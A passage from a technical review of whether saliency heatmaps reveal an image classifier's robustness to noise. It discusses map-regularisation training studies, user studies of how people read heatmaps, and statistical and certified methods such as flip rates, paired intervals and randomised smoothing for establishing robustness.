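| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, sculpture) | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains are largest where backgrounds matter most, which is consistent with the models relying less on backgrounds than before. Sketches often have no background. The maps also changed as intended. For ViT-B, the share of pixels correctly labeled in the maps as object or background rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

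Extra training and masks could each improve a model without any help from the map, so the controls matter. Chefer and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time. Accuracy in percent on three of the test sets was:

| Version | ViT-B: ImageNet | ViT-B: ImageNet-A | ViT-B: ObjectNet | DeiT-B: ImageNet | DeiT-B: ImageNet-A | DeiT-B: ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
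| All three losses | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 | 80.5 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| No background loss | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 81.0 | 13.2 | 33.0 |
| No foreground loss | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 80.3 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| No classification loss | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 81.0 | 15.5 | 36.1 |

DeiT-B gained only 0.3 points on ImageNet-A when it was fine-tuned without the background loss, compared with 4.3 points with it. The masks and the confidence boost were still in place, so lowering relevance on the background seems to have caused most of the 4.3-point gain. ViT-B still gained 4.6 points on ObjectNet without the background loss, compared with 7.1 with it, so other parts of the procedure mattered as well.

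The gains were similar for the 500 classes in the fine-tuning set and the 500 outside it, so the models had not just learned from extra examples of the tested classes. Two older methods that use masks to reduce input gradients on the background raised ViT-B's ImageNet-A accuracy only to 17.5% and 18.9%. Masks and fine-tuning alone were therefore not enough in this test, although Chefer and colleagues had trouble finding good settings for those methods.

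The ablation lacks two useful controls. One would fine-tune with the classification loss alone. The other would give each photograph the mask from a different photograph and leave everything else unchanged. If the wrong masks produced similar gains, the position of the relevance would be an unlikely cause.

Chefer and colleagues report that training without a classification loss produces maps close to the object masks while accuracy "plummets", so a good-looking map doesn't guarantee an accurate model. In their table, ViT-B lost 3.7 points on ImageNet, though DeiT-B lost none.

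These results do not show that a stable map indicates robustness to noise. The training moved relevance onto objects but did not optimize for similar maps from clean and noisy inputs. The test sets measure robustness to distribution shift, not to speckle or blur.

### Matching the maps of clean and corrupted images

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) trained directly for map similarity, using class activation maps, an earlier method related to Grad-CAM. A class activation map is the sum of a convolutional network's last feature grids, each multiplied by the weight the final layer gives it for a class.

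The procedure alternates between two stages. In the first, the network learns to make its heatmaps for the clean and corrupted versions of an image both close to the original network's heatmap for the clean version, for several of the highest-scoring classes at once. In the second, it trains on clean and corrupted images with their correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues report mean corruption error, a rescaled error rate that can exceed 100 (lower is better):

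| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.2 | 73.2 |
| Label training only | 82.0 | 69.2 |
| AugMix, a data-augmentation method | 42.5 | 61.4 |
| AR2, both stages | 30.4 | 48.7 |

The second row is the most useful control because it omits the map stage but keeps the training on labelled corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, label training accounts for 12.2 points of the improvement and the map stage for 51.6. Taken at face value, this is the strongest result in favour of making maps agree.

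However, the control looks weak. Training with labels on images with Gaussian noise reduced the error on that noise only from 186.0 to 166.0, much less than one would expect when the training and test images have the same corruption. If Zhang and colleagues simply skipped the map stage, the control also had half as many training steps.

AugMix had a harder task because it produced one network for all 15 corruptions, whereas AR2 produced a separate network for each, trained on the same type of corruption it was tested on. The specialised networks still transferred fairly well. Of 210 CIFAR-10 tests with a corruption not used in training, only seven gave a higher error than before.

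Predictions also depend mathematically on these maps. In a network that averages its last feature grids before the final layer, the logit of a class is the average of its class activation map, plus a constant. Suppose the map for "cat" is (4, 2, 1, 1) and the map for "dog" is (1, 1, 2, 0). If both constants are zero, the logits are 2 and 1. If the corrupted image gives exactly the same two maps, it must give the same logits and the same answer.

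AR2 keeps the final layer fixed during the map stage, and its loss as written compares maps that haven't been normalised. Matching the maps therefore also pushes the corrupted image's logits towards those of the clean one. Some or all of the benefit may come from this change in the logits rather than from where the highlighted regions are. A control could match only the averages of the maps and let their patterns differ.

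The AR2 results may not carry over to relevancy heatmaps, because a full set of unnormalised class activation maps contains the logits and a printed GAE heatmap does not.

Zhang and colleagues say that shifts in the heatmaps correlate strongly with lost accuracy in ordinary networks, but they support this with eight example images rather than a correlation coefficient.

### Matching the evidence after an image moves

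*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) argues that agreement between maps is useful only if the maps are faithful. Its method cuts an image into regions and adds them one at a time to a black image, choosing at each step the region that most supports the model's prediction, until the class score reaches 0.7. Training then encourages the model to rank the corresponding regions in the same order after the image is flipped or otherwise moved.

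The results for ViT-B include a plain fine-tuning control and six earlier methods that regularise maps. These are some of the figures, with accuracy in percent except in the corruption column, where lower is better:

| Version | ImageNet | Corruption error | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 81.44 | 40.86 | 36.13 | 16.00 | 35.43 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.15 | 42.03 | 36.55 | 19.59 | 29.29 |
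| CGC | 82.50 | 38.98 | 39.12 | 19.65 | 35.75 |
| R2ET | 77.18 | 47.05 | 32.17 | 9.69 | 27.44 |
| New method | 82.58 | 38.75 | 40.87 | 21.09 | 36.74 |

Plain fine-tuning explains 3.6 of the 5.1 points gained on ImageNet-A, but it can't explain the new method's improvement in corruption error, because it made that error worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method used a learning rate of 0.00005 and plain fine-tuning appears to have used 0.0002. The higher rate may have caused some of plain fine-tuning's decline on sketches.

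Four of the six earlier methods increased the model's corruption error, including R2ET, which was designed to produce stable explanations. Regularising maps can therefore reduce robustness, at least with the settings Jiao and colleagues used.

Accuracy on the transformed images rose only slightly. Averaged over cropping, rotation, warping and scaling, the gain was 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network. ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse at cropped and rotated images. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between the regions highlighted for ViT-B before and after an image was flipped rose from 0.14 to 0.27. CGC scored 0.13 on that test, below the untreated model, even though it reduced corruption error on the full ImageNet. The maps can therefore change a lot while accuracy changes little, and a more robust model may not have steadier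 maps.

Jiao and colleagues also compared training on the whole order of regions with training on the final set alone. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 82.18% and 82.20%, but accuracy under noise was 53.12% with the order and 45.46% without it. Accuracy differed by less than 0.4 points under blur, weather and digital damage.

This ablation holds more constant than the comparison with plain fine-tuning, but it doesn't fully isolate the map's effect. To rank regions, the model processes many partly blacked-out images, and the loss is lower when it recognises the class from the right fragments. Practice with incomplete images might itself improve robustness to noise. A control with as many masked images but randomly chosen target regions would separate that effect from the map's. The paper also still contains drafting notes, including one that quantitative support for an example "should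 be supplied", so its figures may change.

### Copying attention without copying robustness

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026), Ponnock controlled the attention maps and measured robustness. The teacher was a small vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Ponnock trained three kinds of student to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, with three training runs of each kind. The first started from random weights. The second started from the teacher's weights and was fine-tuned. The third also started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention matrices while it learned the classes.

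The copying students reproduced the teacher's attention almost perfectly. Their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's attention weights, which is 0 when the weights are identical, was 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned students. Their attention also changed the least when images were corrupted. The average cosine similarity between attention on clean and corrupted images was 0.810 for the copying students, 0.742 for the fine-tuned students and 0.750 for those trained from scratch.

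If steady attention indicated robustness, the copying students should have come first. To test them, Ponnock divided accuracy on shifted images by accuracy on ordinary ones and averaged this ratio over four test sets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. When training followed a common rule, which stops a run once clean accuracy levels off, the copying students trailed the fine-tuned ones in every run. The gap mostly closed when they completed the full 300 passes through the training data:

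| Run | Copying student stopped after | Gap at that point | Gap after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 passes | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 220 passes | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 290 passes | 0.018 | 0.011 |

Ponnock had decided in advance to count only gaps of at least 0.01, and two of the three runs ended with smaller ones. Attention barely changed during the extra training. In the first run, the measure of attention's structure had settled by pass 24, while the robustness ratio rose from 0.437 at the early stop to 0.490 at the end. Attention maps from those two points would have looked nearly the same, even though the later network was more robust.

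ImageNet-C, which contains noise, blur and other common corruptions, is closer to the question of input noise. On these images, the copying students kept about 71% of their clean accuracy after full training, the fine-tuned student 75% and the student trained from scratch 72%. The students with the steadiest attention kept the smallest share, but this is partly because the measure is a ratio. Multiplying each share by clean accuracy gives roughly 62–63% correct for the copying students, 67% for the fine-tuned student and 61% for the student trained from scratch. The fine-tuned student did best on both measures, despite having the least stable attention. Ponnock tested only one run each of the fine-tuned and scratch students on these corruptions and bases no main conclusion on these results.

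In the last experiment, Ponnock deliberately altered attention by adding a penalty that made different patches attend to different places, using four strengths with three runs each. The strongest penalty changed how much attention differed between patches by more than half the gap between the copying and fine-tuned students, but in the direction away from the fine-tuned students. Clean accuracy after full training did not fall. At matched accuracy, the average change in the robustness ratio stayed within one percentage point at every strength, with no trend.

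This null result comes from a small experiment. The 95% intervals around those averages were ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. All the students were small transformers with the same teacher, and Ponnock altered only one property of attention, in one direction. Ponnock concludes that the missing robustness probably lay in the students' internal features, but did not measure those features directly.

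The study also used attention maps rather than relevancy heatmaps, which combine attention with gradients. Because of the gradients, relevancy heatmaps could in principle show a difference in features that the attention maps did not, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them.

### From a training method to its maps

These experiments suggest that if a convolutional network is known to have had adversarial training, its gradient maps will be steadier under mild noise, on average over many images. There is also fair evidence that moving relevance off the background helps image transformers under some distribution shifts.

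The reverse inference, from a steady map to a robust model, is much weaker because steady maps have other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 networks had robust training and that 9 of those 10 have steady maps. Suppose 27 of the other 90 also have steady maps, because of a smoothing method, a flat map or copied attention. Only 9 of the 36 networks with steady maps then had robust training, so inferring robust training from a steady map would be right 25% of the time, compared with 90% for inferring a steady map from robust training.

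A single pair of heatmaps is even weaker evidence. Bansal and colleagues averaged over 1,735 photographs and Bhusal and colleagues over 1,000, and readers can infer little about any one pair of maps from an average difference between two groups. Even if they correctly guessed that a network had robust training, they would not know its error rate, as the ImageNette network with 13.5% accuracy under attack shows.

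## How people read heatmaps

When a paper shows heatmaps of a clean and a noisy input side by side, readers have to judge whether the two look alike and whether they look sensible. Researchers have tested how well people make related judgements.

### What a review of 68 studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. It includes only studies that measured how well people performed a task, not how much they liked the maps. More than half used Grad-CAM.

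Of the 68 studies, 47 compared performance with and without maps. Maps helped in 26 of these, made no difference in 33 and hurt performance in 14. The counts overlap because one study can report several outcomes, for example for different kinds of image. Müller warns that the counts show only that an outcome occurred, not how large it was.

The effect of heatmaps depended heavily on the task. They helped most when people had to find out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't, such as the background. They rarely made people more accurate at classifying images themselves with a model's help. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, physicians graded images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Maps improved their accuracy only when the disease was present, and led some of them to diagnose disease in normal images.

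Maps also tend to make people agree with a model, whether or not it is right. In one reviewed study, people with maps agreed more with the model's unsure predictions and less with its confident ones. Noise often lowers a model's confidence, as it did in the malaria experiments, so this bias could make people accept answers to noisy inputs too readily.

### Predicting a network's answers

A reader who judges a model from a few printed maps has to guess how it will behave on other inputs. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this task in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, half of which were wrong. Some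 participants also saw a map for each of the 12, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph out of 14. The network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%.

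Participants also overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on only six of the 14 photographs (42.9%). They correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. In the paper's conclusion, the last two figures are 49.2% and 43.8%, probably because they cover only participants who saw maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these outcomes.

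The maps changed what people paid attention to. Of the features that participants with maps said the network responded to, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast and lighting, which have no location to highlight. Many common corruptions change these properties.

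*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. One group saw attribution maps while studying, another saw no maps, and a third saw control maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. The first experiment had 242 participants.

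Müller reports the results of what appears to be the same work, published by Colin and colleagues in 2022. Attribution maps helped people predict the output of a biased classifier and of one that distinguished similar leaves. People made worse predictions with the control maps than with no maps. Attribution maps did not help when a classifier often confused two similar species of fox. So people can learn something about a particular model from its maps, but the maps may not help them predict its mistakes.

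### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw four possible answers for the same image, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps.

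The results for Grad-CAM, in percent, were:

| | Bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that participants believed | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Correct choice from four maps when the model was right | 71.2 | 51.2 |
| Correct choice from four maps when the model was wrong | 26.4 | 30.0 |

The first two rows show how often wrong answers come with convincing maps, which the PIXEL figure did not. If half of all predictions were right, the ones participants believed would be right only 52% of the time for birds and 56% for ImageNet.

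Participants who compared four maps did much better when the model was right, so the maps contained useful information. When the model was wrong, participants did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Noise matters because it can make a model wrong, which is when the maps helped least.

Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before choosing it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

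*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, because such ratings vary a lot between people. The criticism concerns methods that explain an image by comparing it with parts of training images. It applies less to the test with four maps, in which participants only picked an answer.

### Spotting a model that relies on the wrong cue

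In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

One model had learned to rely on backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 with both plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a normal model. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. The maps highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that the highlighting was not where they expected it, but some still recommended the model.

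Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one trained with some wrong labels and one whose top layer the researchers had reset. They did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, rarely because of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions in tasks they know nothing about.

The same research group then asked whether people can find a problem they have not been told to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The other group got no warning. The median ratings, on the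 same scale, were:

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. The only participants who rejected the spurious model were those who had been warned and saw these scores. SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, lowering the model's median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 means that participants were undecided.

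Heatmaps can also highlight features that the network doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks to rely on a small text tag and others to ignore it, then compared their maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On photographs of dogs, the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the plain gradient maps and the ideal map was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that ignored it. A reader who saw the tag highlighted could not have known from the map whether the network used it.

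The maps were even less useful when the cue was a blurred background. None of the attribution methods tested reliably showed that a network relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious cues.

### How expectations create confidence

People often judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what they would have looked at. In the 2020 study of dog classifiers, 30% of participants with plain gradient maps and 40% of those with SmoothGrad maps gave this as the reason for their rating of the normal model. This is a sensible way to check whether a model relies on backgrounds, but a weak way to check whether it is robust to noise. A heatmap can highlight the dog in both the clean and the noisy photograph, as the reader expects, even if the model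 has changed its answer to the wrong breed.

Some studies judge heatmaps by how well they highlight what people expect. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting they thought relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven maps for the same phrase. The ranking measures how well each map matches human judgement, not how faithfully it reflects the model.

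*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study design that reduces the influence of readers' expectations. Its 200 participants saw heatmaps for photographs with at least two kinds of object. They had to work out each map's target without knowing the text prompt behind it, and learned the correct answer only afterwards. A similar test for noise could hide the model's answer until readers had said what they thought the map showed.

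People may trust a heatmap more even when it comes from a less accurate network. In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 participants found maps more sufficient and trustworthy when they came from networks with both adversarial training and smoothing. This preference fits the networks' robustness, since they withstood attacks better than ordinary ones, but they were less accurate on clean images.

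Maps that look similar can rank the pixels very differently, as in the randomisation tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of the same pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had an average SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001.

### How selected examples create confidence

Authors often choose the examples they print, as they may have done for the PIXEL figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean and noisy maps look alike for 80% of inputs to a robust model and 40% of inputs to a fragile one. If three pairs were chosen at random, the maps would look alike in all three 51% of the time for the robust model and 6% for the fragile one. That result would be good evidence of robustness for a reader who knew both rates. But if the authors made 50 pairs and printed the three most similar, both models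 would almost certainly produce a convincing figure, so the figure would be almost no evidence of which model produced it.

Small samples can mislead experts too. Müller describes a study in which AI developers who had found an apparent problem in a few heatmaps stopped looking for others. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that researchers have published many ways to make heatmaps but very little on which examples people should examine.

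### From these experiments to noisy inputs

None of the tasks that Müller lists for the 68 studies involves judging from paired maps whether a model is robust to noise, and neither do the newer experiments described here. Applying the results of these studies to that task is therefore an inference.

A pair of heatmaps, one for the clean input and one for the noisy input, might be easier to use than a single map, because the clean map gives readers something to compare the noisy one with. It might also be harder, because readers have to judge both how much the map changed and whether the change matters. In interviews, AI developers have said that heatmaps help them look for a model's weaknesses and work out why it lacks robustness. But developers can investigate further, while the reader of a printed figure usually can't.

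The results in Müller's review that are closest to this question concern adversarial images, and they are mixed. In one study, heatmaps helped people predict a model's wrong answers more when an attack had caused the errors than when they were ordinary errors. In another, people identified dog breeds in adversarial images with a model's help, and heatmaps made them less accurate. Müller suggests that people who did not know the breeds may have accepted the model's wrong answers.

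A direct experiment could use several models whose accuracy under noise is known. One group would see randomly chosen pairs of maps and estimate how often each model fails. A second group would make the same estimates from the clean and noisy inputs alone. If the first group's estimates were no better, the maps would not have helped people judge robustness.

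## How to establish robustness to noise, and what a heatmap can add

Anyone who can make a heatmap for a noisy input can also record the model's answer to it, usually with much less computation. The best evidence for a claim such as "this model is robust to Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.2" is therefore the model's answers to noisy inputs. A testable claim of this kind specifies the type of noise, its maximum strength, and the harm ruled out, such as a loss of more than two points of accuracy.

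### Accuracy at each strength

The basic measurement is the accuracy of the model and a comparison model at several noise strengths between zero and the limit. Without the comparison, readers can't tell whether a five-point drop in accuracy is good or bad, because some kinds of noise are much harder than others.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model by adding up its errors over five noise strengths and dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 made 80% as many errors as AlexNet. On clean images it made only 55% as many, so noise removed much of its lead. A second score subtracts each model's clean error first to measure only the decline. Both scores are useful. A model whose error rate rises from 40% to 45% declines less than one whose error rate rises from 10% to 30%, but the second is still the better choice for noisy images.

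Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers to state whether they trained on the test corruptions, as Rust and colleagues did in the PIXEL paper.

Testing at only a few fixed noise strengths can leave gaps. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) scored how much visual information each corrupted image had lost, from none to all. The standard ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise covered 44% of that range and almost none of its milder half. When they tested strengths across nearly the whole range, two versions of ResNet-50 swapped places in the accuracy ranking. A claim of robustness "up to strength s" therefore needs tests at mild strengths too.

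### Equal accuracy, different flip rates

Accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Suppose two models each answer 100 clean inputs and one noisy copy of each (the numbers are invented):

| Clean answer, then noisy answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 78 | 66 |
| Right, then wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong, then the same wrong answer | 16 | 3 |
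| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 0 | 1 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 82% | 82% |
| **Noisy accuracy** | 80% | 80% |
| **Flip rate** | 6% | 31% |

Noise barely changes model A's answers, but it changes almost a third of model B's, which happens to gain nearly as many right answers as it loses. Model A is the better choice for a user who needs consistent labels for the same photograph.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) worked out how far accuracy limits the flip rate when the options of multiple-choice questions are reordered. Their argument also applies to noise. If noise changes the model's answer to an input, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the clean and noisy error rates, here 18% + 20% = 38%. It also can't be smaller than the change in accuracy, here 2%. The two accuracy figures are therefore compatible with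 any flip rate from 2% to 38%.

Shen and colleagues found that, under Gaussian noise, a vision transformer was more accurate than an adversarially trained convolutional network but less often kept the answer it had given on the clean input. The convolutional network must have kept more of its wrong answers or corrected fewer of them.

A model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores its input. Ok and colleagues found that one method of making answers steadier worked partly by making the model repeat the same wrong answer to a question. A robust model should keep its answer when noise doesn't change the right answer, and change it when the right answer changes. *VisualFLIP* (2026) tests the second requirement with pairs of images that differ in a detail that changes the right answer. Among pairs on which a model gets at least one image right, it counts how often the model gives both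 images the same answer.

### How close the answers came to flipping

The change in margin shows how much support an answer lost, even if the answer stayed the same. For each noisy copy, the tester should take the score of the label predicted on the clean input and subtract the highest score among the other labels, so that a negative margin means the prediction flipped. The four noisy copies of the invented sentence pair from the start have an average margin of 0.4, a drop of 1.1 from the clean input, although only one answer changed.

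Margins from different models aren't directly comparable, because doubling every logit doubles every margin without changing any answers. It is better to report the drop in margin as a share of the model's own clean margins. The lowest few per cent of margins are also worth reporting separately, because those predictions will flip next.

Good evidence suggests that a model's answer is more likely to flip when the gap between the probabilities of its two leading options is small. Ok and colleagues tested 41 language models on 12 benchmarks. For a typical model and benchmark, a randomly picked question whose answer changes when the options are reordered has about an 85% chance of having a smaller gap than one whose answer stays the same. Reordering options isn't noise, but the result sets a useful standard for heatmaps. A heatmap takes more work to produce than the gap, so it should predict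 flips that the gap misses.

### Intervals over examples and noise seeds

A different random seed gives different noisy copies of the inputs, so the reported figures need uncertainty intervals that account for both the choice of inputs and the choice of seeds.

Because the clean and noisy answers come from the same inputs, the tester should compare them in pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this when two models answer the same questions, and the calculation also works for one model before and after noise. Each input scores −1 if noise made the answer wrong, +1 if noise made it right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy, which is −2 percentage points for both invented models. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +3 for model A and from about −13 to +9 for model B, so 100 inputs are too few to show that noise lowers either model's accuracy by at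 most two points. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side of the average would take about 2,300 inputs for model A and 11,500 for model B.

Extra noisy copies of the same inputs are a poor substitute for extra inputs. Suppose a tester makes 10 copies of each of 200 inputs and finds a flip rate of 10%. If all 2,000 results were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 points. If the copies of each input all flip or all hold, there are only 200 independent results, and the standard error is 2.1 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles repeated answers to one question by resampling them as a group. The tester can likewise draw 200 inputs at random with replacement, keep all 10 copies of each, recompute the flip rate, and repeat this many times. Ghosal and colleagues resampled whole patients in the same way.

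Testing many settings also risks false positives. Fifteen kinds of noise at five strengths give 75 comparisons between two models, and about four would pass a 5% significance test by luck even if the models were equally robust. *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons made, not just the ones an author chooses to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to more than two models.

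These intervals describe one trained model. A claim about a design or a training method also needs several training runs.

### Worst cases and certificates

Testing a model on copies with random noise shows little about how it handles noise chosen to cause an error. To test that, the tester has to search for the worst change, usually by following the model's gradients, and report how often the search finds an error at each size of change.

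Failing to find a small input change that flips a model's answer is weak evidence that the model is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that such a result covers only the attack used, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A guarantee requires a proof that no change below a given size can flip the answer.

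Their method, randomised smoothing, builds a new classifier g out of an existing one, f. To classify an input, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer to every input within a distance

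R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian number falls below with probability p.

For example, take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, so R = 0.25 × 2.93 = 0.73. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that length could shift 100 pixel values by about 19 each on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

The proof assumes nothing about f. It identifies the classifier that would be easiest to flip out of all those with these probabilities. That classifier is linear, and R is the distance at which its smoothed version would change its answer. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

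The certificate applies only to g, not to f on its own. If f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "dog" but the photograph itself as "cat", g classifies the photograph as "dog" with a certified radius, while a tiny change to the photograph may change f's prediction. A heatmap of f at the original photograph wouldn't explain g's prediction either. The certificate also guarantees only that g's prediction stays the same within the radius, so a certified prediction can still be wrong.

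In practice, p_A isn't known exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They used one minus that bound for p_B. In the example, using these bounds lowers R from 0.73 to 0.64. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of the test photographs, and correct on 67% ignoring the certificate. For their best classifier at a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

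Accuracy is lost partly because f has to recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained it on such images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a way to avoid training a model from scratch, but the certificate then covers the whole system, including the network that removes the noise.

The certified region is also a ball, so only the total length of the change counts. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on regions of other shapes, since a ball is a poor fit for some kinds of noise, such as look-alike letters. If a substitution changed 20 pixels by 100 steps each, the change would have a length of about 1.75, well outside the radius of 0.73, even though a reader would hardly notice it.

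### Choosing and drawing the maps

Heatmaps can support the direct measurements once those have been made. *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a tutorial for the image-degrading software package nrtk, calls the link between saliency maps and robustness "currently unclear", but it gets several practical details right.

Authors should choose the examples at random before looking at any maps, and the draw should include wrong answers. This prevents the selection problem in the PIXEL figure, where every panel showed a correct prediction. If errors are rare, authors can draw separately from the flipped and unflipped copies, as long as they report the share of each. Each map should have the model's answer and margin beside it, because readers can't recover either from the colours.

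Both maps in a pair should explain the same class, even if noise changes the prediction. The tutorial uses the true class throughout. The class predicted for the clean input is also a reasonable choice, and it doesn't require labels. When noise changes the prediction, a third map for the newly predicted class shows which parts of the noisy input supported it.

The maps should also share one colour scale. The tutorial fixes its scale at −1 to 1 for every image, so if relevance values shrink under noise, the colours look fainter.

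### Measuring similarity against baselines

A printed pair of heatmaps shows only two inputs, so the paper should report the average and spread of a similarity score across every pair in the test set. The randomisation tests showed that rank correlation and the overlap of the brightest patches are better measures than cosine similarity.

The tutorial reports correlations between the clean map and the maps at three strengths of simulated camera shake. They were 0.44, 0.29 and 0.22 for a picture of a ship, and 0.03, −0.06 and −0.12 for a picture of a cat. The maps changed more as the shake increased. But with only two pictures and no baseline, we can't tell whether 0.22 is high or low for this method.

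LIME and SHAP estimate scores from random samples, so they can give different maps for the same input, and this variation needs to be checked before any noise is added. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* ran such methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset. SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run on two of the four datasets, while on another dataset the rankings from a method called DiCE were close to those of a random control. If two runs on the clean input correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 between clean and noisy maps isn't evidence that the noise had any effect. GAE has no random step, so it doesn't need this check.

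Three baselines then help to interpret the score. Suppose the average rank correlations are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pair of maps | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean and noisy copy, tested model | 0.82 |
| Two different images, tested model | 0.55 |
| Clean and noisy copy, same model with random weights | 0.40 |
| Clean and noisy copy, a less robust model | 0.80 |

If the maps of different images also had an average similarity of 0.82, the noisy map would be no more similar to the clean one than to the map of an unrelated image. The randomised model shows how much of the similarity comes from the method and the image rather than from anything the model has learned. High similarity in the randomised model would suggest that the maps trace outlines or are nearly flat.

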